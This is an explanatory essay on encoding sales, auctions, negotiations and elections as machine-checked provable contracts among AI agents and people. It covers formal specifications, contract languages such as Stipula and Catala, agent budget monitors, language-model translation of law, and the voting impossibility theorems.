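# Encoding negotiations, auctions, markets and elections as provable contracts among AI agents and people

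## What a provable contract is

A provable contract is a set of rules in a formal language, joined to a device or program that allows an action only after checking that it complies with those rules. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed the idea as part of a plan for controlling very capable AI, but it also has uses in bargaining, auctions, trade and voting. These all run on rules, and in principle people could write those rules precisely enough for a machine to prove things about them and enforce them on every participant. Researchers have already machine-checked the rules of some auctions, exchanges and elections. Contracts that bind many AI agents at once are mostly still proposals.

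Here, an AI agent is a program that pays, books, bids or bargains for a person or organisation, called its principal. The principal's instructions are text, which cannot make an agent comply, as Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*. Human contracts work partly because whoever breaks one may be penalised. The law does not generally treat an AI agent as a person who can be held liable for a breach, and even if it did, the agent might have no reason to care. This is why there is interest in rules that prevent a breach instead of punishing it.

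### Specification, implementation, proof

Ada owns a bicycle, and Ben has 100 euros to buy it. They want the bicycle and the money to change hands together or not at all. Neither wants to go first, so they use an escrow, a neutral holder that keeps what each deposits until a stated condition is met.

A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of which actions and outcomes the rules permit. For this sale it needs only two facts: who holds the money (Ben, the escrow or Ada) and who holds the bicycle (Ada, the escrow or Ben). That makes nine combinations. The specification can be a single line:

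Ada holds the money ⇔ Ben holds the bicycle

The double arrow means that both halves are true or both are false. Five of the nine combinations satisfy the line: the finished sale, and the four in which Ada does not have the money and Ben does not have the bicycle. In the other four, either Ada or Ben has received something and the other has not.

Nothing in that line settles how the exchange takes place. That is the job of the implementation, the program that carries out the rules. Here it could consist of four operations:

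- Ada deposits the bicycle with the escrow.
- Ben deposits the money with the escrow.
- If the escrow holds both, it passes the money to Ada and the bicycle to Ben in one indivisible step.
- If the sale falls through, the escrow returns whatever it holds to the person who deposited it.

The proof that this program meets the specification goes through the operations one at a time. At the start Ben has the money and Ada has the bicycle, so both halves of the line are false and the line holds. Suppose it holds at some later moment. If Ada then deposits the bicycle, Ben did not already have it, so by the line Ada did not have the money, and both halves are still false after the deposit. Ben's deposit works the same way. The swap makes both halves true at once. A refund can happen only while the sale is unfinished, and it leaves each of them with what they started with. No operation breaks the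 line, so it holds after any sequence of operations, including those a tester would not have thought to try, no matter who chose the sequence or why.

Suppose instead that the programmer had split the swap into two steps, first paying Ada and then releasing the bicycle. Between the steps, Ada has the money while the escrow still has the bicycle. The line is false at that point, so the proof fails. If the program crashes there, Ben has paid but has not received the bicycle.

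People do this work in a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq) for writing definitions and proofs and checking them mechanically. The proof checker is the part that users need to trust. It is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, another proof system, that is about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

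Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. There are about a trillion strings of 40 binary symbols, but if the problem splits into two halves of 20 symbols each, there are only about two million candidates to try. This is why Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to do well by breaking proofs into smaller goals. The prover doesn't need to be trusted, because a sound checker will reject any invalid proof that an incompetent or hostile prover produces.

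The computer scientist George Necula used this difference in the 1990s to develop proof-carrying code. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that it will satisfy certain specifications, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Early applications covered fairly modest properties, such as type safety (roughly, that a program never treats one kind of data as another). Tegmark and Omohundro argue that recipients can now ask for much more, because machine learning can find proofs too complex for people to construct. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division of labour to AI answers, each of which would come with a machine-checkable proof.

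### Auctions, trades, negotiations and elections as mechanisms

All four of these processes are mechanisms. A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports or actions into an outcome and payments. If there are n participants and participant i submits a message mᵢ, the mechanism is a function f:

f(m₁, …, mₙ) = (x, p₁, …, pₙ)

Here x is the outcome and pᵢ is what participant i pays, with a negative number for someone who receives money.

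In an auction, the messages are bids. Suppose three people bid 70, 90 and 120 euros for a painting. If the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, the third bidder gets the painting for 120 euros and the others pay nothing. If the winner pays the second-highest bid instead, the third bidder still gets the painting but pays 90 euros, so this is a different mechanism.

Ada and Ben's trade is a mechanism with very few messages, since each of them either deposits or does not. If both deposit, Ben gets the bicycle and pays 100, and Ada pays −100, meaning she receives 100. Otherwise nothing changes hands. An exchange with thousands of traders has the same form, except that the messages carry prices and quantities and the outcome is a list of matched orders. In an election, the messages are ballots, the outcome is a winner or a set of seats, and the payments are normally zero.

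A negotiation fits less obviously because the parties take turns and respond to each other, but the function can take the whole sequence of moves as its input. If Ada asks for 100, Ben offers 80, Ada comes down to 90 and Ben accepts, the outcome is a sale at 90. If time runs out before anyone accepts, the outcome is no deal. The mechanism fixes who may make an offer and when, what counts as accepting it, and what happens if nobody does, but the parties still decide how to bargain.

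Once someone has written a process as a function, they can ask exact questions about it, such as whether any combination of messages produces a forbidden outcome, or whether a participant can gain by misreporting what they want. Researchers in mechanism design, the branch of game theory that looks for rules that produce a desired result, have long studied such questions on paper. Tegmark and Omohundro classify giving people and corporations incentives that fit the well-being of others as a mechanism design problem.

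### From smart contracts to provable contracts

In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro traces the idea back to Nick Szabo, who in 1997 described smart contracts as contracts that hardware or software would enforce in place of the law. The term now usually refers more narrowly to a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. The program holds assets and moves them according to its code. Ada and Ben could use one if both things they wanted to exchange existed on the ledger, which is possible for money but not for a bicycle.

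Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contract removes that restriction. They defined it in 2023 as secure hardware that controls an action by first checking that the action complies with a formal specification. Their examples include drones, robots, factories and GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems. A drone would not take off without a proof that the flight was safe, and a DNA synthesiser would not run without a similar proof. Compliance would no longer depend on fear of a court, because the machine could not perform the forbidden action. Omohundro later allowed the checking software to run on either secure hardware or a blockchain.

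As he describes it, each participant proposes an action together with a proof that it meets the contract's requirements, and the action goes ahead if and only if the proof passes the check. Whoever writes the contract can therefore state a constraint and leave the participants to choose and justify their actions, instead of programming a response to every situation that can arise, as a smart contract requires. Suppose Ben's agent asks the escrow to release the bicycle. Its proof obligation, the exact statement it must prove first, is that the line about Ada's money and Ben's bicycle will still hold afterwards. This is easy to prove if the escrow holds Ben's 100 euros and the request is for the complete swap. If Ben has not paid, the statement is false, so his agent cannot prove it, however capable it is. Ciliberto and colleagues have worked out a gate of this kind, the Airlock, for one agent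 under one contract.

Omohundro says that provable contracts can also govern dealings among several AI systems and people, and that they can encode the rules of negotiations, auctions, marketplace transactions and elections. He doesn't work out any of these examples, so this is best read as a claim about how expressive formal languages are. That claim is plausible, because any rule precise enough to be a function can be written in Lean. It is weaker evidence that anyone can build the rest of such a system.

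Rules also need to change, so Tegmark and Omohundro define the provable meta-contract, a provable contract that governs how other provable contracts are made or changed. Their examples include an exact voting procedure for updating a contract, a requirement that contracts obey local law and, at the top, a set of basic human values that every contract must satisfy. A marketplace could quite easily let its members change the escrow's deadline by a two-thirds vote, provided somebody proves that the revised program still satisfies Ada and Ben's line, but nobody knows how to write basic human values as a specification.

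The 2023 paper describes itself as a manifesto and acknowledges that some of the parts do not yet exist. Its most urgent examples are weapons, laboratories and chips. In 2024 Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber addressed social institutions more explicitly, arguing that money, contracts, voting and the structures of government would all need updating for a society full of AI. They suggested that people could formalise the underlying rules, design protocols with provable effects, and have theorem-proving AI systems help produce secure hardware to run them. This proposal was only an outline, and the accompanying list of fourteen projects includes specification libraries, sensors and an unpickable lock, but no auction, exchange or ballot.

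When asked whether anyone understands human values well enough to formalise social systems, Omohundro suggested starting with mechanisms that people can already define, such as prediction markets and quadratic voting. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell claims that pay out if some event occurs, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. In quadratic voting, participants spend credits on votes, and the credits needed equal the square of the number of votes cast on a question, so two votes take four credits and three take nine. Formalising these mechanisms would give people confidence that the system they use implements the mechanism they chose. This is a much smaller and more achievable aim than proving a society safe. It would not establish that quadratic voting is a good way to make decisions, and a proof that the votes are added correctly would not prevent one person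 from posing as several voters.

### Three gaps

Ada and Ben's contract for the bicycle can go wrong in three ways. The specification may not capture what they meant, the implementation may not match the specification, or the implementation may not have the expected effect in the world. A proof rules out the second failure. It cannot rule out the others, because a proof relates one formal text to another, and neither people's intentions nor physical events are formal texts.

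Nancy Leveson, whose approach to safety engineering Tegmark and Omohundro praise, makes the same point in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes. She writes that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". This somewhat understates the value of verification. Programs are long and full of mistakes, and a checked proof means that Ada and Ben need not read the program. They have to understand the specification and trust the checker, both of which can be short.

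But they do have to understand the specification, and the one in this example has a gap. A program that accepts both deposits and keeps them for ever satisfies it, since Ada never gets the money and Ben never gets the bicycle. "Or not at all" was presumably supposed to mean that each of them gets their property back. They can add a clause with a deadline for returning it and prove that the program respects that clause, but the specification still doesn't require the bicycle's brakes to work. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) opened a well-known attack on program verification with a question from J. Barkley Rosser to someone who offers an exact definition to match his vague intuition: "How do you intend to show that they are the same?" A proof can show that two formal definitions agree, but it can't show that a definition matches a vague intuition. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024),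 who favour formal guarantees, accept in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that it is hard to write specifications for complex problems without leaving a substantial gap between what was specified and what was intended. It helps to try the specification on awkward cases and have the people who will live under the rules look at the results.

The gap between the implementation and the world has an equally long history. In 1960 an American early-warning system mistook the rising moon for a missile attack. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argued that a proof that the system was correct would not have avoided the problem, and that such proofs for automatic launch systems should not reassure anyone. In a passage that Ladkin quotes, he explained that designers first form a model of the problem and then build a program in terms of that model. If the model leaves out the moon, a correct program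 will still report an attack when the moon rises. Ladkin considers Smith's conclusion about verification drastic. It is too sweeping if it means that proofs are worthless, but it is right that they don't show whether the model matches the world.

In the sale, the program's record that Ben holds the bicycle is only an entry in memory, and it may be wrong. The courier may have left the box with a neighbour, or the bicycle may not be in the box. A program with a valid proof may also run on hardware that does not behave as the proof assumed. Omohundro notes that certain patterns of access can flip bits in ordinary memory chips.

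Tegmark and Omohundro propose modeling more of the world, with formal descriptions of hardware, tampering and what an adversary can physically do. They argue that this effort is unavoidable because if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. The argument rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. The faulty escrow, for example, had no proof of safety because it could reach the state in which Ada had the money and Ben had nothing. The theorem gives no protection against events that the axioms fail to describe, such as a theft, which is not among the escrow's nine combinations. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore state their guarantees relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects its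 surroundings, and ask that it err on the side of including too many possible effects.

A larger model helps, but it still leaves a gap between the model and the world. If the specification includes the courier's scanner, Ada and Ben still need to know whether a scan means that the bicycle arrived. At some point the contract has to rely on an oracle, a source that supplies facts about the world. Trust in the oracle has to rest on evidence, such as tamper-resistant sensors, several independent readings, or an inspector whom both sides accepted in advance. Ada and Ben also need to agree beforehand who bears the loss if the inspector is wrong.

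## Writing the rules in a formal language

Ada and Ben's sale had one rule and no deadline, but most deals have deadlines, prices that depend on what happens, and consequences for anyone who doesn't do their part. Suppose one AI agent sells another 100 hours of computing at 2 dollars an hour. The seller has 24 hours to deliver, the buyer gets 10 per cent off if delivery is late, and the deal lapses after 48 hours. That description would be enough for two people who trusted each other, but programmers could easily turn it into different programs.

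A drafter can find most of the missing detail by answering six questions:

- Who are the parties? The seller, the buyer and an escrow.
- Which facts can change? Who holds the 200 dollars, whether the seller has delivered, and how much time has passed.
- Which events change them? A deposit, a delivery, the passing of hour 24 and the passing of hour 48.
- Who may cause each event? Only the buyer can deposit and only the seller can deliver. The clock does the rest.
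- Which outcomes do the rules permit? The seller ends up with 200, 180 or 0 dollars, and the buyer gets back whatever remains.
- What follows a breach? A discount after hour 24 and a full refund after hour 48.

The answers involve choices that the original description left open. "Deliver" here means handing over an access code that is good for 100 hours, because running the whole job on one machine would take more than a day. The clock starts when the buyer pays, though it could have started when the agents agreed. Using a single code for all 100 hours avoids the question of how to discount a delivery that is only partly late. If the seller could supply 60 hours on time and 40 late, the discount might apply to the whole price, which gives 180 dollars, or only to the late hours, which gives 192.

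### The deal as a state machine

The answers fit into a diagram with six states and five transitions:

```
Offered
  |  buyer deposits $200, and the clock starts
  v
Due ---- seller delivers by hour 24 ----> Paid: seller $200
  |  hour 24 passes
  v
Late --- seller delivers by hour 48 ----> Paid late: seller $180, buyer $20
  |  hour 48 passes
  v
Cancelled: buyer $200
```

The full price is 100 × 2 = 200 dollars and the late price is 0.9 × 200 = 180. If the seller delivers t hours after the deposit, the seller receives p(t) dollars:

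p(t) = 200 if t ≤ 24

p(t) = 180 if 24 < t ≤ 48

p(t) = 0 if t > 48, or if the seller never delivers

The escrow returns 200 − p(t) to the buyer. After depositing the money, the buyer has no more payments to make, so only the seller can break this contract.

This kind of diagram is a state machine, and it is already a specification. It specifies what each agent may do next at every moment, so a gate can use it to decide whether to allow an action. With so few states, a program can also check every path. But state machines grow quickly. If the seller could deliver the hours one at a time, the diagram would need a separate state for every number of hours delivered, unless the drafter added a counter.

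### Contracts built from smaller contracts

Peyton Jones, Eber and Seward (2000), in *Composing contracts*, developed a different approach for finance. They built contracts out of smaller contracts, using a library of operations called combinators. University of Texas at Austin's *Finance Combinators* lists the ones from a 2003 revision. The contract "one USD" gives its holder a dollar, "scale" multiplies a contract by a number, "at" delays it until a set time, and "cond" picks one of two contracts depending on a fact. "Zero" carries no rights and no duties. The seller's side of the computing hire becomes:

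```
(at 24 (cond delivered-by-24
         (scale 200 (one USD))
         (at 48 (cond delivered-by-48
                  (scale 180 (one USD))
                  (zero)))))
```

At hour 24 the seller receives 200 dollars if the code has arrived. Otherwise the seller waits until hour 48 and receives 180 dollars or nothing. The buyer's side is the same expression with "give" in front.

The advantage is that an agent could calculate the value of the whole contract from the values of its parts and use it to compare offers. If the seller has a 90 per cent chance of delivering on time, an 8 per cent chance of delivering late and a 2 per cent chance of never delivering, the contract is worth 0.9 × 200 + 0.08 × 180 = 194.40 dollars to the seller, ignoring interest and the cost of the computing. But delivery appears in the expression only as a fact that somebody observes. The expression does not include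 an obligation for the seller to deliver or a rule against anyone else doing so. It also changes the deal slightly, since a seller who delivers at hour 3 has to wait until hour 24 for the money.

### Duties that arise when someone breaks another duty

Lawyers would describe the deal in terms of duties, permissions and prohibitions, which are the subject of deontic logic. This logic has an operator O, where O(p) means that p ought to be the case. In the standard version, O(p) is true if p holds in every ideal situation, meaning one in which all the parties keep all their duties. This definition works well while the parties comply, but it causes problems once someone breaks a duty.

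Let d mean that the seller delivers by hour 24, and let r mean that the buyer gets the discount. Suppose the seller is late. Four statements seem to describe the position:

1. O(d): the seller ought to deliver on time.
2. O(d → not r): it ought to be that, if the seller delivers on time, the buyer gets no discount.
3. not d → O(r): if the seller does not deliver on time, the buyer ought to get the discount.
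4. not d: the seller did not deliver on time.

In every ideal situation, the seller delivers on time and the buyer gets no discount, so O(not r) follows. But the seller was in fact late, so O(r) also follows, which means the buyer both ought and ought not to get the discount. Standard deontic logic does not allow this, so four reasonable statements become inconsistent.

Rewriting the third statement as O(not d → r) removes the contradiction but makes the statement empty. The seller is never late in an ideal situation, so "if the seller is late, then r" is true in every ideal situation, whatever r stands for. The same reasoning would show that a late seller ought to pay a million dollars. This puzzle, known as Chisholm's paradox, arises because the logic has only one set of ideal situations, and the discount for lateness applies in a situation that is already less than ideal.

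Contract languages mostly get round this by attaching duties to times and states. Crafa, Laneve and Sartor (2021), in *Pacta sunt servanda*, designed a language called Stipula for this purpose. In Stipula, a permission is a function that a named party can call while the contract is in a given state, and a prohibition is the absence of such a function. A duty is a scheduled event that carries out a penalty if the party has not performed by the deadline. Their main example is a bicycle rental, in which the contract holds the borrower's payment until the rental ends. In the same style, the computing hire looks like this:

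```
@Offered Buyer : pay [y] (y == 200) {
    y ⊸ wallet
    now + 24h >> @Due  { }                  => @Late
    now + 48h >> @Late { wallet ⊸ Buyer }   => @Cancelled
} => @Due

@Due Seller : deliver (code) {
    code → Buyer
    wallet ⊸ Seller
} => @Paid

@Late Seller : deliver (code) {
    code → Buyer
    0.9 * wallet ⊸ wallet, Seller
    wallet ⊸ Buyer
} => @PaidLate
```

The two lines with ">>" schedule the deadlines. At hour 24 the contract moves to Late if it is still in Due, and does nothing if the seller has already delivered. The arrow with a circle moves an asset, so whatever one holder gains, another loses, while the plain arrow only sends information. The contradiction disappears because the duty to deliver on time applies only in Due and the discount applies only in Late, and the contract is never in both at once.

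This translation has a bug. Stipula runs a scheduled event before any function call that arrives at the same moment, so a seller who delivers at exactly hour 24 finds the contract already in Late and receives 180 dollars instead of the 200 given in the state diagram. To match "within 24 hours", the drafter has to schedule each event one second later. Finding this bug requires knowing the language's rules about time as well as reading the code.

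Another common mistake is a clause that can never apply. If the drafter swapped the two deadlines, the refund would come due at hour 24, before the contract could be in Late, so it would do nothing. If the seller never delivered, the buyer's money would then stay in the wallet for ever. *Decidability Problems for Micro-Stipula* (2025) studies how to detect such clauses, using a smaller version of the language that keeps only the order of events.

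Symboleo, another language for legal contracts, lets people check properties written in temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually". For example, they could check that if hour 24 passes without a delivery, the seller never receives more than 180 dollars. This property describes what follows an event, without referring to ideal situations. According to *A Web-Based Environment for the Specification and Generation of Smart Legal Contracts* (2025), Symboleo can also generate smart contracts from a specification, and people have used it for several kinds of supply-chain contract.

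All of these solutions encode a duty only as a consequence for breaking it. Suppose another customer offers the seller 30 dollars extra for the first day's computing. By delivering late, the seller earns 180 + 30 = 210 dollars instead of 200. The state machine, the combinators and the Stipula program all permit this. That is fine if both principals regard the 20 dollars as the price of a later delivery. If they regard lateness as a wrong, they need to add a larger penalty or a record that affects future dealings. Crafa and colleagues point out that a court can order a party to perform or to pay damages, but a program imposes either remedy only if somebody has written it in.

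### General rules with exceptions

Statutes usually state a general rule and then list exceptions. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko built a programming language around this pattern, and *Catala* (2021) explains that they wanted the code to stay close enough to the legal text for lawyers to follow it. In outline, the price of the computing would read:

```
The seller receives 200 dollars,
  except that if delivery comes after hour 24, the seller receives 180 dollars,
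    except that if delivery comes after hour 48 or never, the seller receives nothing.
```

A breach causes no contradiction here, because the exception replaces the general rule. The nesting matters because if the drafter attached both exceptions directly to the first line, both would apply to a delivery at hour 50 and give different amounts. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) note in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* that Catala requires the programmer to commit to one interpretation of a text, but helps to catch inconsistencies and gaps.

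Catala is well suited to calculating how much somebody owes once the facts are known, but less suited to controlling who may act and when. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes adding operators for duties and time to it. For contracts between AI agents, a state machine with timed events, as in Stipula, is probably the best starting point, because the gate has to decide on each action as it arrives. A drafter can still write a complicated price as a rule with exceptions and attach it to the relevant transition.

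### Limits on what an agent may use

The computing hire contract governs what two agents do to each other. A principal may also want a contract with its own agent that limits how much the agent can spend on the job. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), a preprint from January, proposes a format for this. It opens with a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days before anyone noticed, at a cost of 47,000 dollars.

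An Agent Contract has seven components, C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ). For an agent whose job is to find the 100 hours of computing, they could be:

- I, the inputs: the order, in a set format.
- O, the outputs: an access code, with a minimum quality.
- S, the skills: the tools the agent may use, such as searching for suppliers but not making payments.
- R, the resources: a separate budget for each, for example 50 calls to outside services and 100,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.
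- T, the time: a starting moment and a maximum duration.
- Φ, the success criteria: conditions with weights, which count as met when the weights of the satisfied conditions reach a threshold.
- Ψ, the termination conditions: events that end the contract regardless of success, such as an exhausted budget or a cancellation.

The contract starts in a drafted state and becomes active once the resources are available. It then ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated. If an agent passes work to other agents, the budgets it gives them must not total more than its own.

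A monitor outside the agent adds up the resources the agent has used after each action and stops the agent when it reaches a limit. The monitor can't interrupt a call to a language model, because the number of tokens is known only when the call returns. A single call that uses many tokens can therefore exceed the limit, and the monitor can only prevent the next call.

The definitions also contain a small inconsistency. An agent satisfies a resource constraint if its use is less than or equal to the budget, but the contract is violated if its use is greater than or equal to the budget. An agent that finishes the job with its fiftieth call out of 50 has therefore both fulfilled and violated the contract, although Ye and Tan say that every contract reaches exactly one final state. Anyone who tried to prove that claim in Lean would quickly run into the problem. Changing one symbol and stating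 which condition comes first would fix it.

*Agent Contracts* reports four experiments, all with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash models. In the largest, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. The contract limited the agents to 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, while agents without a contract had no token limit and up to six rounds. With the contract, average use fell 90 per cent, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the variance was 525 times lower. The success rate fell from 60.0 to 52.9 per cent. This difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The average run under contract used about 7 per cent of its token limit, so most of the reduction probably came from the lower limit on rounds and from prompts that told the agents to be economical.

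In another experiment, three agents worked in sequence on 50 research topics. The budgets handed down never exceeded the total, because the software enforced that rule when it created them. The monitor stopped one runaway agent, but only after the agent had used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000. On 50 logic puzzles, the success rate rose from 70 to 86 per cent when the contract allowed more time and reasoning. In 24 crisis-communication tasks, contracts reduced token use by 23 per cent with no significant change in quality.

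The framework looks useful for preventing runaway costs. It is not yet a provable contract, because nobody has proved that the monitor matches the definitions, and Ye and Tan leave formal verification to future work. After a breach, the agent stops, but the framework does not define what the agent owes anyone else.

### Translation by language models

Writing formal rules by hand takes time. For *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025), one researcher translated 332 legal provisions into Python in two weeks, at about five minutes a paragraph. Lorenzo and colleagues estimate that a section of tax law takes several hours, and the French tax code runs to about 3,500 pages. Language models could do much of this work, but measurements so far suggest they are better at producing plausible translations than correct ones.

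Lorenzo and colleagues tested models on 89 provisions of French law that people had already translated into Catala. GPT-4.1 produced valid syntax 2.2 per cent of the time without examples and 88.8 per cent with 16 examples in the prompt. Two smaller models reached 93.3 per cent after extra training on Catala. These figures measure only syntax, as the researchers did not run the programs to see whether they gave correct answers. In the outputs they examined, models invented end dates and, in one case, dropped an exception. A translation of the computing hire could similarly leave out the late discount and still have valid syntax.

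In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to turn Dutch environmental law into decision models, which take facts about a planned activity and work out, for example, whether it needs a permit. The Dutch government already had its own versions in daily use. Graus gave GPT-5.1 the law and the inputs and outputs of the official version, then ran both versions on 13,080 combinations of inputs. On average, they agreed on 51 to 53 per cent of the cases for each decision model. Taking the best of five attempts, 19 of the 58 translations (33 per cent) matched the official version completely. Someone writing a new contract would have no official version to compare against, and so could not tell which attempt was best.

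Some of the disagreement comes from oddities in the official models, many of which contained a placeholder with a fixed value. But a translation for wind-turbine noise had nearly the same structure as the official model and agreed with it on only 30 per cent of cases. Inspecting a translation's structure is therefore a poor way to check it. Long sentences also made the generated models less similar to the official ones, which is a good reason to draft contracts in short sentences.

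Where no official version exists, researchers can compare several translations. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models formalise ten provisions of EU law. They then used a solver, a program that searches for combinations of facts, to find every case on which two versions disagreed. About half of the 304 pairs similar enough to compare disagreed on at least one case.

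Some of these disagreements arose because the law is ambiguous. Eight models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act bans a system that sorts people by race for police use, and legal commentators also read the clause differently. Other disagreements were due to errors, as when one model required two conditions in a case about a gym membership where the law needs only one of them. The method can't find a mistake that both versions in a comparison share. In the gym case, two models made the same mistake about when a term counts as individually negotiated, so comparing those two would not have revealed it. Vernie and Grabmair also gave the models only the text of each article, whereas a lawyer would look at definitions, guidance and case law.

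*GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) found that translation of the EU's data protection law was most reliable for rules with explicit triggers. Humans still had to check narrow exceptions, rules that depend on a party's role, and duties that people break by failing to act. The computing hire has explicit triggers, but its main breach is a failure to act. Human checkers can also miss errors. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested a model on just four legal statements, and its sole author missed three of the model's failures until he was preparing the paper.

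Newer models may well do better, and a short commercial contract should be easier to translate than a statute. It would still be sensible for the buyer's and seller's agents to translate the deal separately and use a solver to compare the two versions. If one had written "before hour 24" and the other "by hour 24", the solver would return delivery at exactly hour 24 as a case where the versions disagree. The buyer and seller could then decide, before either agent signs, who gets the 20 dollars in that case.

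## Choosing which properties the rules should guarantee

A solver can show that two translations of a contract agree, but both may describe a bad deal. Before proving anything, the participants have to decide which properties they want the rules to have, and economists have shown that no rule can satisfy some combinations of properties. If a drafter requires every action to satisfy such a combination, no action will ever be allowed. Entering the combination into a proof assistant as a set of assumptions is worse, because anything follows from a contradiction and the proof checker would then accept a proof of any claim about the contract.

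### Six properties

Take a mechanism f(m₁, …, mₙ) = (x, p₁, …, pₙ) in which each message is a report of somebody's preferences. People commonly ask for some of the following:

- Efficiency: no other outcome would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. If participants can pay each other, this means that goods go to whoever values them most.
- Strategy-proofness: no participant can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report.
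- Voluntary participation: nobody expects to do worse by taking part than by staying out.
- A balanced budget: p₁ + … + pₙ = 0, so the mechanism needs no outside money and keeps none.
- Majority consistency: if one candidate would beat each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote, that candidate wins.
- Non-dictatorship: no single participant's preferences settle the outcome regardless of what everyone else wants.

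Strategy-proofness has an exact form. Let uᵢ be participant i's true utility, mᵢ an honest report, m′ᵢ any other report, and m₋ᵢ the messages from everyone else. The mechanism is strategy-proof if, for every i, every m′ᵢ and every m₋ᵢ,

uᵢ(f(mᵢ, m₋ᵢ)) ≥ uᵢ(f(m′ᵢ, m₋ᵢ))

The LessWrong post *Strategyproof mechanisms impossibilities* explains that strategyproofness is attractive because participants don't need to think about what the others will do. A principal can simply tell its agent to report the truth. A weaker property, Bayesian incentive compatibility, requires only that honesty gives each participant the best result on average when everyone else is honest.

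A Condorcet winner is a candidate who would beat every other candidate head to head. In *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover*, Holliday, Norman and Pacuit (2021) wrote this definition in Lean and proved in a few lines that any candidate whom more than half the voters rank first is a Condorcet winner. A candidate can be a Condorcet winner without such a majority, and some elections have no Condorcet winner.

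### Arrow's theorem

Three firms buy computing together. They want a joint ranking of suppliers A, B and C, so that they can go to the next supplier when the first is full. Their own rankings are:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | A | B | C |
| Firm 2 | B | C | A |
| Firm 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three firms prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority votes on each pair therefore form a cycle and give no ranking.

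Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that turn every possible combination of individual rankings into one joint ranking, with a finite number of voters and at least three alternatives. It uses two conditions:

- Unanimity: if every voter ranks A above B, so does the joint ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the joint order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B.

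The only rules that satisfy both conditions are dictatorships, in which the joint ranking always copies one fixed voter's ranking. John Geanakoplos found a short proof of this, which Nipkow rewrote for Isabelle in *Social Choice Theory in HOL*.

1. If every voter puts B either first or last, the joint ranking must also put B first or last. Suppose it had A level with or above B, and B level with or above C. Every voter could then move C above A without moving either of them past B. By independence, the joint order of A and B and that of B and C would stay the same, so C could not be above A. But every voter now prefers C to A, so by unanimity C must be above A.
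2. Start with B last on every ballot, which puts B last in the joint ranking. Then move B to first place on one ballot at a time. By the end B is first in the joint ranking, and by step 1 it can never be in between, so it jumps from last to first when one particular voter changes. Call this voter the pivot.
3. The pivot decides the order of A and C. Suppose the pivot prefers A to C, and let the pivot put B between them. Voters who changed before the pivot put B first, and those after put B last. Everyone now orders A and B as they did just before the jump, when A was above B in the joint ranking. Everyone orders B and C as they did just after it, when B was above C. So A is above C, whatever the other voters think of those two.
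4. Repeating the argument with C in place of B gives a voter who decides the order of A and B. This has to be the same person, because the first pivot changed the joint order of A and B in step 2, when nobody else was changing anything. The pivot is therefore a dictator.

Independence alone rules out nearly every voting rule in the smallest case of Arrow's theorem. With two voters and three alternatives, there are 36 combinations of rankings and 6³⁶ possible rules, or about 10²⁸. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (Kerber, Lange and Rowat, 2018) describes a 2009 computer search in which Tang and Lin found that only 94 of these rules satisfy independence. Six of the 94 ignore the voters, two each copy one voter's ranking, and two each reverse one voter's ranking. The other 84 can produce only two joint rankings, which differ in the order of a single pair. Adding unanimity leaves only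 the two rules that copy a voter. Tang and Lin extended the result by hand to larger groups and obtained a new theorem that implies Arrow's.

Independence is therefore the natural condition to give up. The Borda count, which gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, violates it. In the firms' example, all three suppliers tie with 3 points each. If firm 2 changes its ranking from B, C, A to B, A, C, the scores become 4 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, so A moves ahead of B although no firm has changed how it ranks A against B. Firm 2 can also gain by lying. If its honest ranking is B, A, C, it can turn B's defeat into a tie by reporting B, C, A.

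### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Most elections need only a winner, so it would be reasonable to hope that a rule could avoid Arrow's problem by not producing a full ranking. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that the problem comes back as soon as people also want strategy-proofness. Suppose nine agents vote under plurality, where the candidate with the most first places wins:

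| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | A |

If everyone votes honestly, A wins with four votes, even though five of the nine voters rank A last. If the last two voters vote for B instead, B wins by five votes to four, a result those two prefer. B is also the Condorcet winner, beating A by 5 to 4 and C by 7 to 2, so plurality is not majority consistent either. The lie improves the result for most voters here, but it works only for agents that can predict the other votes. A contract among agents of unequal ability should probably not reward that ability.

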